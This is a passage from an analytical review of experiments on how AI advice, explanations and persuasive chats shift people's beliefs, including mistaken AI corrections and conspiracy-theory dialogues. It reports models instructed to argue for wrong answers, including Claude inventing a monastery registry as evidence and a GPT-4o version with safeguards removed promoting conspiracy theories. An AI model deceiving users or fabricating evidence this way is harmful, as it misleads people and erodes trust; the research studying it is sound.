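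Payment did not solve the problem. In that last experiment, participants who had money at stake and AI advice got 14% of questions right, declined to answer 7%, and got 79% wrong. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about four cents for participants without AI. The sums were small, and the researchers did not test whether larger ones would have made people more careful.

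**Expertise** probably protects people, but the evidence is indirect. The quiz players were experienced and lost few right answers. In the study of praise, trained tutors followed wrong labels less often than the online participants did. Yet the tutors were no better at the task without AI, judging 69.6% of items correctly against 71.4% for the online group. Their training may have made them more willing to trust their own judgement without making it more accurate. They also rejected more of GPT-4's right labels, and their overall accuracy with the labels displayed was 70.3%, compared with 74.2% for the online group. The groups also differed in average age (22 and 39), so profession may not fully explain the results.

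How firmly people hold a right answer depends partly on how difficult the question is. Someone who correctly guesses the colour of a uniform has little reason to resist a confident suggestion of another colour, whereas a quiz player who has counted along the periodic table can see that carbon is wrong. Gor and colleagues recorded whether teams were confident in their first answers. When neither AI backed a team's right answer, confident teams gave it up in five of 56 cases and unsure teams in three of six. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but one would expect unsure teams to give up right answers more often. A high loss rate on obscure film details therefore can't be applied to beliefs that people feel certain about.

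The used-car study suggests that **agreement between AI outputs** can make wrong advice harder to resist. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge each price three times, using the photographs, the written specifications, and both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and a random half also saw the two partial ones. The researchers selected listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the advice more likely to be right.

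Participants nonetheless treated agreement between the two partial verdicts as confirmation. When the partial verdicts agreed and the combined one was wrong, people who could see the agreement rejected the advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% of those who could not. Seeing disagreement made almost no difference (46.7% versus 46.2%). The wrong verdicts with agreement came from only eight listings, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. All three verdicts came from one model, and two answers from the same model may share a mistake. Users who ask a chatbot to check its own answer face a similar risk.

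**The AI's past record** is the factor these studies reveal least about, because none of them varied it at random. Quiz players could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail over several rounds. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% during play. In the study of praise, Chen and colleagues made sure that GPT-4's first five labels were right so that participants would not lose confidence in it. That may have made the later errors more persuasive, since people can discount an AI once they have caught it making mistakes. Participants in the used-car study never learned whether a verdict was right.

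The film experiments have the opposite limitation, because their AI was nearly always wrong. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. This matters for newer models because if people check a reliable system less, each of its mistaken corrections may be more likely to succeed, even as the number of them falls. Suppose one system wrongly disputes 20 of every 100 right answers and users give in a quarter of the time, while a better one disputes only five but users give in 80% of the time. Users would lose five right answers with the first system and four with the second, so cutting mistaken corrections by three quarters would reduce the harm by only a fifth.

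## Wrong verdicts with and without an explanation

ChatGPT's fact checks in the 2023 headline experiment gave a verdict and reasons for it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), a team led from the MIT Media Lab, tested the effects of the two separately. They showed some participants only a verdict and others the same verdict with an explanation written by GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They conclude in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that explanations made wrong verdicts more persuasive. Their tables support this for news headlines, but the verdict alone produced most of the change in belief.

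### Design of the experiment

Participants recruited online in the United States each rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw the AI's verdict and could revise the rating. The slider started at the first rating, so people who did nothing kept their answer. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

Of the 589 people who judged news headlines, 289 were randomly assigned to see verdicts alone and 300 to see verdicts with explanations. Another 610 people judged trivia statements. The published paper concentrates on the headlines. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, an earlier preprint (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), covers both groups.

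The researchers obtained the explanations by having GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for every headline, whether the headline was true or false. They started with 40 headlines and ten explanations for each, ranked the explanations by similarity to the headline and lack of repetition, and checked the top-ranked ones by hand. They kept 28 headlines, each with one explanation for the right verdict and one for the wrong verdict. One true headline reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland. GPT-3's explanation for the wrong verdict was that he had never done so and had only visited troops in Germany.

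Danry and colleagues call the wrong verdicts and their explanations "deceptive", although GPT-3 was only completing a sentence the researchers had started. In the terms used earlier, these are planted errors. Because the explanations were selected, they were probably better than GPT-3's usual output.

### What the verdict did and what the explanation added

The table gives participants' average ratings after they had seen the AI's verdict, calculated from the regression coefficients in the published paper.

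| Statements | Right verdict, bare | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict, bare | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |

When no explanation was given, wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points and raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, compared with correct verdicts. Adding an explanation to the wrong verdicts moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline.

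The paper's text gives larger figures for true headlines: a fall of 1.72 points from the bare wrong verdict and a further 0.72 from the explanation. Those figures misread the regression. Let *T* be 1 for a true headline, *W* be 1 for a wrong verdict and *E* be 1 if the verdict came with an explanation, with each of them 0 otherwise. The fitted equation is

*rating = 1.68 + 1.94T − 0.07E + 0.71W + 0.22TE − 1.72TW + 0.32EW − 0.72TEW*

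For a false headline with no explanation, *T* and *E* are both 0, so a wrong verdict changes the rating by 0.71. For a true headline with no explanation, the *TW* term (−1.72) also applies, so the change is 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01. Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict changes the rating by a further −0.07 + 0.32 = 0.25 for false headlines and −0.07 + 0.22 + 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.25 for true ones.

On false headlines, the coefficient of 0.32 (*p* = 0.009) means that explanations widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong verdicts. It does not test the 0.25-point difference between wrong verdicts with and without an explanation.

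After correct verdicts without an explanation, participants rated true headlines 1.94 points more believable than false ones. Wrong verdicts without an explanation reduced that gap to 0.22 points. Wrong verdicts with an explanation reversed it to −0.28 points, meaning participants found the false headlines slightly more believable.

On trivia, by contrast, bare wrong verdicts had a larger effect than on headlines, and adding explanations made no statistically significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less personally at stake in trivia and need less persuading. GPT-3's arguments about trivia may instead have been too weak to help. When it had to deny that Australia is wider than the Moon, for example, it gave the Moon a width of 2,159,000 kilometres, several hundred times the real figure.

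### Whether wrong explanations persuade more than right ones

The published title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs "more often" than honest ones. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a project page for the public, repeats the claim that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive. An abstract accompanying *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*, the data release by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, does not include that claim.

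The claim is based on how far ratings moved, not on how often people changed them. When verdicts came with explanations, wrong ones moved ratings further than right ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 points on false headlines. Both differences are statistically significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison.

The regression behind it has a single predictor, whether the verdict was wrong, and does not control for participants' first ratings. Those ratings matter because a person who first rates a false headline 1 cannot lower the rating when the AI rightly calls the headline false, but can raise it by up to four points when the AI wrongly calls it true.

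The final ratings and the average changes give the average first ratings, if nearly all the changes were towards the verdict. These come to about 3.25 for true headlines and 2.0 for false ones. Separate calculations for right and wrong verdicts give almost the same values, which supports the assumption. The next table uses these first ratings to compare how far people moved with how far they could have moved.

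| Explained verdict | Average change | Room to move | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headline, rightly called true | 0.54 | 1.75 | 31% |
| True headline, wrongly called false | 0.94 | 2.25 | 42% |
| False headline, rightly called false | 0.39 | 1.00 | 39% |
| False headline, wrongly called true | 0.68 | 3.00 | 23% |

The advantage of wrong explanations is smaller on true headlines and reverses on false ones. For both kinds of headline, people moved a larger share of the available distance when the AI's verdict was "false" than when it was "true". They may have found "false" more convincing, whether or not it was right.

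The results for verdicts without explanations support that reading. If this group started from the same average ratings as the group given explanations, as random assignment makes likely, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 0.64 points and a right one raised it by 0.37. Much of the difference in effect between wrong and right verdicts therefore appeared even without GPT-3's explanations.

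An earlier experiment by the same team points the other way. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading a GPT-3 explanation. They scored each rating by how close it came to the truth:

- **True headlines:** accuracy rose from 53.1% to 83.9% after right explanations and fell to 41.7% after wrong ones.
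- **False headlines:** accuracy rose from 62.7% to 79.3% after right explanations and fell to 25.8% after wrong ones.

On true headlines, right explanations moved people almost three times as far as wrong ones. The early experiment was small and did not test verdicts without explanations, but a general advantage for wrong explanations should have appeared there too. The results also do not support the paper's title, "just as convincing", because a significant fall in accuracy shows only that wrong explanations persuaded people to some extent.

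A fairer test would compare participants whose first ratings were equally far from the AI's verdict. The data are public, so other researchers could run this test and also count harmful reversals. The averages don't show how many there were, because an average first rating of about 3.25 means that many participants were unsure about the true headlines or already disbelieved them.

In experiments by He and colleagues, GPT-5.1's mistaken corrections lowered trust in true headlines by about as much as GPT-3's did. Those experiments did not include verdicts without explanations, so they do not show how much GPT-5.1's arguments contributed. A current model can probably make a better case for a wrong verdict than GPT-3 could, so the extra quarter of a point from GPT-3's explanations may well underestimate the effect of explanations from newer systems. GPT-3 also stated its reasons without hedging,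 and this confident wording may have contributed to the effect, but the researchers did not vary it.

### Reflection, trust and knowledge

After the main task, participants answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. People who do well on such tests are generally better at spotting false news. In this study, higher scores did not significantly change the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. The estimates are all small, so a high score is unlikely to give strong protection, but three questions are a rough measure and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

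Trust in AI mattered more. Each additional standard deviation of trust increased the effect of an unexplained wrong verdict by 0.35 points on false headlines and 0.23 on true ones. Trusting participants were also more affected by explained wrong verdicts, but Danry and colleagues found no sign that trust increased the additional effect of explanations. The direction of causation is uncertain because participants rated their trust at the end, when those who had noticed the AI's errors had good reason to give it a low score.

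Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to wrong explanations of false headlines. For each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge, participants rated false headlines 0.16 points lower after a wrong verdict without an explanation, but only 0.05 points lower after one with an explanation. With an explanation, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable lost most of their small advantage over other participants, but they were still no more gullible.

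Even that finding is tentative. It comes from one of many interaction tests (*p* = 0.02), and participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback. Reading an explanation can make people feel that they know a subject, so the explanation may have affected both their belief and the knowledge they claimed.

### Whether the explanation had to make sense

The researchers also sorted the explanations by logical validity. An explanation was valid if the verdict would follow from it, assuming it was true. One true headline reported that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force. GPT-3's explanation that no such bill had passed was false but valid, because it would have made the headline false. Another true headline reported that Biden's approval ratings had fallen in a new poll. GPT-3's explanation that conservative groups had paid for the poll was invalid,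 because the ratings could still have fallen.

The preprint and the published paper disagree about what invalid explanations did. According to a sentence in the preprint, they significantly increased belief in false headlines when they supported a wrong verdict, but the coefficient beside it is negative, −0.35. The published paper corrects the sentence: belief was lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones. The coefficients give average ratings of 2.35 and 2.58, a difference of 0.23 points. (The −0.35 is another interaction term.)

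In Danry and colleagues' study, participants who saw a wrong verdict with an invalid explanation rated false headlines 0.57 points higher than those who saw a right verdict with an invalid explanation. This contradicts their discussion, where they write that they found no effect of invalid wrong explanations on belief in false headlines. The exact size of the difference is doubtful, because the text limits this analysis to explained verdicts, while the table gives the number of ratings for explained and unexplained verdicts together.

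It is also unclear whether the explanations' logical validity made the difference. Each false headline had only one wrong explanation, which was valid for four headlines and invalid for seven. Some of the invalid explanations accompanied particularly wild claims, such as that Dick Cheney was hanged at Guantánamo Bay, which people might have rejected however well GPT-3 had argued. To separate the effect of validity from the effect of the headline, the researchers would have needed a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline.

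For true headlines, the validity of the explanation made almost no difference. The average rating after a wrong verdict was 2.48 with a valid explanation and 2.46 with an invalid one. In another analysis in the preprint, GPT-4 estimated how strongly each explanation would seem to support its verdict. That score predicted changes in belief about false headlines but hardly any about true ones. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but these results give little reason to expect this to help people defend true beliefs against mistaken corrections.

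### An error in the answer key

One of the preprint's sample items is the statement "The black box in a plane is black". The figure showing this item marks the statement as true, and therefore labels as deceptive an explanation that it is false because the box is bright orange, which makes it easier to find after a crash. But flight recorders are orange, so the explanation is correct.

Suppose a participant believes the statement and rates it 5, then reads that the box is orange and changes the rating to 1. This reversal is helpful, but under the key in the figure it would count as harmful. A participant who ignored the AI and stayed at 5 would seem to have resisted deception, and GPT-3's invented claim that the box has matte black paint would count as honest advice.

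The error probably did not affect the results. The preprint's full list of statements gives the correct answer as "false" and labels both explanations correctly, so the mistake seems to be confined to the figure. The item is also in the trivia group and does not affect the headline results.

The full list contains a similar mistake. It correctly marks "Bugatti cars are made in Italy" as false, but labels the "false" verdict deceptive and the "true" verdict honest. If the researchers used those labels in their analysis, they counted one of the 28 trivia statements in the wrong direction.

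Even if every headline is correctly labelled true or false, the explanations can contain errors. One "honest" explanation, for a true headline about NATO and Russia, gives Jens Stoltenberg's title as deputy secretary-general, although he was secretary-general. If a participant accepted this explanation, the experiment would have recorded the improvement in their judgment of the headline but not their mistaken belief about Stoltenberg.

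## A paid quiz in which the AI argued for right and wrong answers

GPT-3's explanations were fixed texts, so participants could not question them. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested live conversation in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz while chatting with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Claude was more persuasive than the human partners when arguing for either right or wrong answers. The researchers later retitled the paper *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

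### How the quiz worked

The 1,242 participants, recruited online in the United States, took part on 10 February 2025. The researchers randomly made some of them persuaders and the rest quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, about 350 had a human partner and about 350 had Claude. Everyone answered ten questions with two options each, drawn from three sets of 18:

- **Trivia:** statements to judge true or false, such as that Ederle was the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel. (False: Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do so.)
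- **Illusion questions:** a real answer next to an invented one, such as whether Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong landed on the Moon first.
- **Forecasts:** events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz.

For each question, the persuader saw a random tag, hidden from the quiz taker, showing which answer to argue for. Claude's instructions described a role-playing game with a consenting partner and told it to always pretend to be steering the partner towards the right answer. Its false claims therefore came from following instructions rather than from mistakes.

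Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Users of an ordinary chatbot have less reason to expect deliberate lies, so they might be easier to mislead. But few people care much about trivia, so the results may not carry over to beliefs that matter to them.

Everyone received £5, and the most persuasive human persuaders and most accurate quiz takers each received a £10 bonus. About one in 14 of the quiz takers who had a partner earned it. The bonuses gave people a reason to try, although any single answer was worth little.

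Quiz takers answered each question only once, after the chat, so the experiment could not count how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The transcripts contain hints that some did. In one, a quiz taker was about to answer, correctly, that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. Their human partner insisted that the ship was the *Terrier*, and the quiz taker replied "Ok".

### Accuracy after right and wrong arguments

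| Persuader | Right answers without a partner | After right arguments | After wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

The DeepSeek figures come from a follow-up with 559 new participants, of whom 185 worked alone. The follow-up replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the two models. On the trivia and illusion questions that both studies used, quiz takers gave the wrong answer 40.0% of the time when Claude argued for it and 34.7% when DeepSeek did, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger fall in accuracy with DeepSeek may therefore be due to the new questions.

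As with the film questions, the fall in accuracy is a minimum estimate of how many right answers people lost. Claude's arguments for wrong answers led people to miss at least 22% of the questions they would have answered correctly alone. The equivalent minimums are 23% for DeepSeek and 11% for the human persuaders.

People who chatted with Claude also rated themselves more confident in their answers, at 78.9% on average, compared with 66.5% for people working alone. But they were no more accurate overall, because Claude argued for the right answer about half the time. Their accuracy was about 69%, compared with 70.2% for people working alone.

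Unequal minimum times may have distorted the comparison. Quiz takers with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while those working alone could move on after 20 seconds. If extra time helps people find the right answer, 70.2% is too low a baseline, which would make arguments for right answers look more helpful than they were and arguments for wrong answers look less harmful.

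### Why compliance and accuracy differ

Quiz takers gave the answer Claude was supposed to argue for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%.

When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz takers' accuracy was only 82.4%, lower than their compliance rate. The two rates differ because some forecasts that counted as "right" turned out to be wrong. Nobody knew the outcomes on the day of the quiz, so the researchers told persuaders how each figure had moved over the previous two weeks. They measured compliance with the "right" answer against that trend, but accuracy against what actually happened. The trend gave the correct outcome for 14 of the 18 questions. On the other four, a quiz taker who accepted the trend counted as having complied with a truthful persuader but was still wrong.

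On the trivia and illusion questions, without the forecasts, participants complied with Claude 94.0% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 40.0% when it argued for a wrong one. Its arguments for right answers raised accuracy by about 14 points, and its arguments for wrong answers lowered it by about 19. The two measures agree, since both imply that people working alone got about 80% of these questions right.

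Given that baseline, a partner with no influence would have had a compliance rate of about 80% when assigned right answers and 20% when assigned wrong ones. Claude's rates were 94% and 40%, so it changed slightly more answers when it was wrong (about 20 percentage points, compared with 14), even though its compliance rate was more than twice as high when it was right.

Persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often, so overall compliance would have been about 50% if they had no influence. It was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders, so Claude raised compliance above that level by nearly twice as much. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded 12 very easy questions, Claude's lead for right answers was no longer statistically significant, but it still led for wrong answers, with 50.2% compliance compared with 40.5% for humans.

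Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and its human opponents were ordinary participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that newer systems also beat skilled persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people.

### Whether right arguments had an advantage

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the difference in size was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.154). Their test appears to treat the 70.2% baseline as exact, although it is an average from only 180 people. Allowing for its uncertainty gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +9 points for the extra harm from wrong arguments, so the true effects could be equal in size or quite different. With DeepSeek, wrong arguments moved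 accuracy 9.2 points further than right ones. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance if scores varied about as much as in the first study.

But accuracy had much less room to rise than to fall. In the first study, people working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, so accuracy could rise by at most 29.8 percentage points but could fall by up to 70.2.

| Persuader | Share of the possible gain from right arguments | Share of the possible loss from wrong arguments |
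|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Human | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 34% | 23% |

By this measure, Claude was almost twice as effective when it was right. Dividing by the possible change is fairer if everyone who would otherwise have disagreed with the persuader could have been persuaded.

Suppose instead that people knew the answer to 40.4% of the questions and could not be persuaded to change those answers. They guessed on the other 59.6% and were right half the time, which gives the same 70.2% accuracy. Arguments for right answers could then change only the wrong guesses, and arguments for wrong answers only the right guesses, each of which made up 29.8% of all answers. Claude would have changed 41% of the wrong guesses and 51% of the right ones, so its arguments for wrong answers would have been at least as effective as its arguments for right ones.

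That assumption is too optimistic about how well knowledge protects people. More than 90% of people working alone had correctly answered each of the 12 easy questions. Comparing Claude's compliance rates with and without those questions implies that people got about 30% of them wrong after it had argued for the wrong answer. Excluding these questions also reversed which of the two effects was larger, giving +15.3 and −10.9 points, so even the comparison in points depends on the choice of questions.

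A cleaner test would compare people who start out equally confident and disagree with the AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes close, because its participants recorded an answer and their confidence before they talked to GPT-4.5. The first conversation was always about a question they had felt sure of. Across two experiments, participants who disagreed with GPT-4.5 switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, correct answers had no such advantage on questions where participants had little confidence. They switched 76% of the time when GPT-4.5 was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

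Arguing for the right answer therefore seems to make the AI more persuasive most when people know enough to check the argument. Averaging over easy and hard questions hides this, whether the change is measured in points or as a share of the possible change. The choice between these measures also affects the results of the conspiracy conversations in the next section, where the shifts in the two directions were also similar in size.

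### How people learned to discount the AI

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Its compliance rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' rate and fell by about one point with each question, while theirs stayed level. At that rate, its lead would have been about four points by the tenth question.

The decline was statistically significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers may have become better at rejecting bad advice while still accepting good advice. But they may instead have grown more distrustful of all Claude's advice, which would be harder to detect when it argued for right answers because most of them would have given those anyway.

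Quiz takers didn't see the correct answers until the end, so they had to judge Claude by what they already knew. In an exploratory analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues found that compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had confidently resisted a wrong argument. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed (60.0% and 59.1%).

It seems likely that catching Claude in a falsehood made people doubt what it told them next, though the experiment did not control who caught it. People who confidently reject a wrong argument probably know more than others, so they might have complied less anyway. But that can't easily explain why people who rejected a human partner's wrong argument did not also comply less.

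Suspicion of AI in general is a weaker explanation. About half of the people with a human partner believed they were talking to an AI, and they complied as much as those who recognised a human. Neither group showed a significant decline when persuaders argued for wrong answers, though the groups were too small to settle the matter. Schoenegger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' style of argument was responsible, and an automated count found more repetitive phrasing in Claude's messages than in those of human persuaders.

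The experiments with GPT-4.5 randomly varied the AI's track record. In the third experiment, the assistant was either right in all of its first four conversations with a participant or wrong in all four, and only some participants saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant disputed a right answer that participants were, on average, 95% confident in. The table shows how often this mistaken correction caused a harmful reversal.

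| Advice in the first four conversations | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants learned to distrust the inaccurate assistant only when they saw the correct answers. When they didn't see them, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still talked almost half of its users out of a right answer. It was slightly more persuasive than the assistant that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant.

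The quiz takers, by contrast, apparently learned something without feedback, possibly because some of the AI's wrong answers were easy to spot. Anyone who has heard of Neil Armstrong can tell that an AI arguing for Lassie Armstrong is wrong. In the GPT-4.5 experiments, the researchers selected earlier questions so that half of the participants' confident answers were wrong. When the assistant disagreed, participants had no reliable way to tell who was mistaken.

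Participants were also more likely to accept the assistant's final, mistaken correction if they had already seen it proved right four times. In that group, 67% gave up their right answer, compared with 38% of those who had received equally good advice without seeing the correct answers. The feedback had shown the first group that two of their own confident answers were wrong, so they may have trusted themselves less as well as trusting the AI more. The participants were undergraduates and each group had only about 40 to 60 people, but the result supports the concern that a generally reliable system's rare mistaken corrections are especially persuasive.

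### Confident wording as a possible mechanism

In one condition of the third GPT-4.5 experiment, participants had no conversation and saw only a message saying that a particular answer was correct. The message persuaded 17% of them to give up their right answer, compared with 42% in conversations. Something the assistant wrote in the conversations must therefore have added to the effect of simply being told an answer.

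Schoenegger and colleagues looked for an explanation by counting hedges ("maybe", "probably") and maximizers ("completely", "absolutely", "totally") in the quiz chats. Human persuaders hedged about 40% more often than the models, and the models used many more maximizers.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups a third factor statistically accounts for. The results suggested that the models gained part of their advantage through maximizers. Schoenegger and colleagues call this a plausible mechanism, and their caution is justified because nobody randomly varied the wording, so persuaders who wrote "completely" may also have differed in other ways that mattered more.

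One such difference is how much the persuaders wrote. The cleaned chat logs contain 9,027 messages from Claude, averaging 29 words, and 3,538 from human persuaders, averaging 13. Claude therefore wrote more than five times as many words in roughly the same number of quizzes. Part of its advantage may come from arguing at greater length.

Claude also invented evidence. In one chat, it had to defend the false statement that Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. It claimed that documents from his years in a monastery listed him as "Luther Martin". When the quiz taker asked which documents, it cited the registry of the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt. A detail like that could persuade someone even without maximizers. In the GPT-4.5 experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success, but that is also a correlation.

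To isolate the effect of confident wording, researchers would have to show people the same argument with and without the words that express certainty. Until someone does this, there is little reason to assume that more hedging would protect users from mistaken corrections. Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that certainty can backfire when people know the answer is wrong, which would fit the drop in compliance after quiz takers had confidently resisted Claude.

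## Conversations for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than the paid quiz, because some believers are strongly attached to them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Belief, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the drop was still there two months later. Dollman (2025), who replicated the analysis in *Debunkbot Analysis*, calls the live conversations an important advance in method, because earlier research on corrections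 had mostly used fixed texts.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The study therefore left open whether an AI could persuade people of falsehoods equally well, which Costello and colleagues called a key question for future work.

About 1.2% of the participants, or roughly 26 people, believed in a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI had the same instruction to argue against these beliefs, so these people could have received a mistaken correction. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −39 to +52, so the estimate is almost uninformative. The researchers also report that this effect differed significantly from the effect on false theories, with a much narrower interval that is hard to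 reconcile with the first. The model may have conceded that the theory was true instead of disputing it.

*Science* has since published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that problems with the public dataset made some published values hard to reproduce, and that the paper and the analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the authors say a reanalysis upholds their findings. The exact effect sizes therefore warrant some caution, though later experiments have also found that AI conversations lower conspiracy beliefs.

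### One model arguing both ways

Four experiments with 3,996 American adults have since tested AI persuasion both for and against conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed it with an AI system randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

The first three experiments, all preregistered, used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version had its safeguards removed, and another was the standard model. The instructions allowed both to lie and invent evidence. In the third experiment, the standard model had to use only accurate arguments. The table gives the average change in belief.

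| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. The standard model's safeguards made little difference.

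The comparison is fairer than the one in the quiz because someone who starts at 50 on the belief scale can move 50 points either way. In the quiz, accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise.

But the experiments had no neutral group that talked about something else. Random assignment reliably shows that the two groups in the standard-model experiment ended up about 25 points apart, but not how much of that gap came from each side, because ratings can drift without any argument. If belief would have fallen by half a point anyway, the standard model's two effects would both be 12.4 points. If it would have fallen by a full point, the argument for the theory would have had the larger effect. In the 2024 study, belief in the control groups fell by 1% and 3% of its starting level. Drift can't easily explain the result with the accuracy instruction, since belief would have had to fall by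 3.2 points on its own for those two effects to be equal.

The average shifts were similar, but shifts of 40 points or more were twice as common when the AI argued against the theory (16% of participants) as when it argued for it (8%). The debunking conversations must therefore also have left more people with little or no change. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds substantially. That is possible, but participants who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, and those who started below 40 could not fall by that much. If more participants started in the upper half of the range, this limit explains some of the difference.

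Other evidence on whether truth has an advantage is mixed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments with GPT-4.5 in which true claims were more persuasive than false ones in conversation, but not when participants saw only a bare hint. The fourth experiment compared AI persuaders with human ones, and only the humans were significantly more persuasive when they argued for the truth. One explanation is that people are bad at lying, in which case the advantage came from the speaker's discomfort and not from the listener's ability to recognise the truth. An AI system that argues as fluently for false claims as for true ones would not help listeners in this way.

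### Undecided people and people who are right

None of this measures how people respond to a mistaken correction. Participants in the two-sided experiments were undecided. A person who moves from 45 to 60 after talking to the AI has been misled, but hasn't given up a confident belief. Some of those who started below 50 leaned towards the truth and may have ended above 50, but average changes don't show how many did.

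The two-sided experiments also did not test mistaken corrections, because the AI never disputed a true claim. It misled people only by supporting theories they already found somewhat plausible. People may react differently when an AI system tells them that something they believe is wrong. In the GPT-3 experiment by Danry and colleagues, for example, "false" verdicts seemed to be more convincing than "true" ones, whether or not they were correct. If denying a claim is generally more persuasive than affirming it, the true arguments in the two-sided experiments had an advantage because they were denials. This could have cancelled out an advantage for falsehood and made the effects equal. To test this, an experiment would need to have the AI argue both for and against true claims as well as false ones.

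The model also had instructions to mislead, so the results leave open how often it would promote a conspiracy theory unprompted.

### Misleading people with true statements

Telling the model to be accurate cut its persuasive effect by more than half when it argued for conspiracy theories, from 11.9 points to 4.8, but hardly changed its effect when it argued against them. Few other interventions in these experiments made an AI system less persuasive mainly when it was wrong.

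Part of the reason is that the model stopped following its other instruction. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it did not. Often it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. The rest of the conversations must therefore have raised belief by about 8 points to produce an overall average of 4.8:

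*0.852 × 8.1 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8*

The researchers attribute the weaker effect largely to the model's failure to comply. By this arithmetic, non-compliance accounts for just under half of the 7.1-point drop, and the rest comes from weaker persuasion in the remaining conversations. An exploratory comparison included only theories for which the model would argue either side. Its arguments for the theory were still 3.1 points less effective than those against it, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

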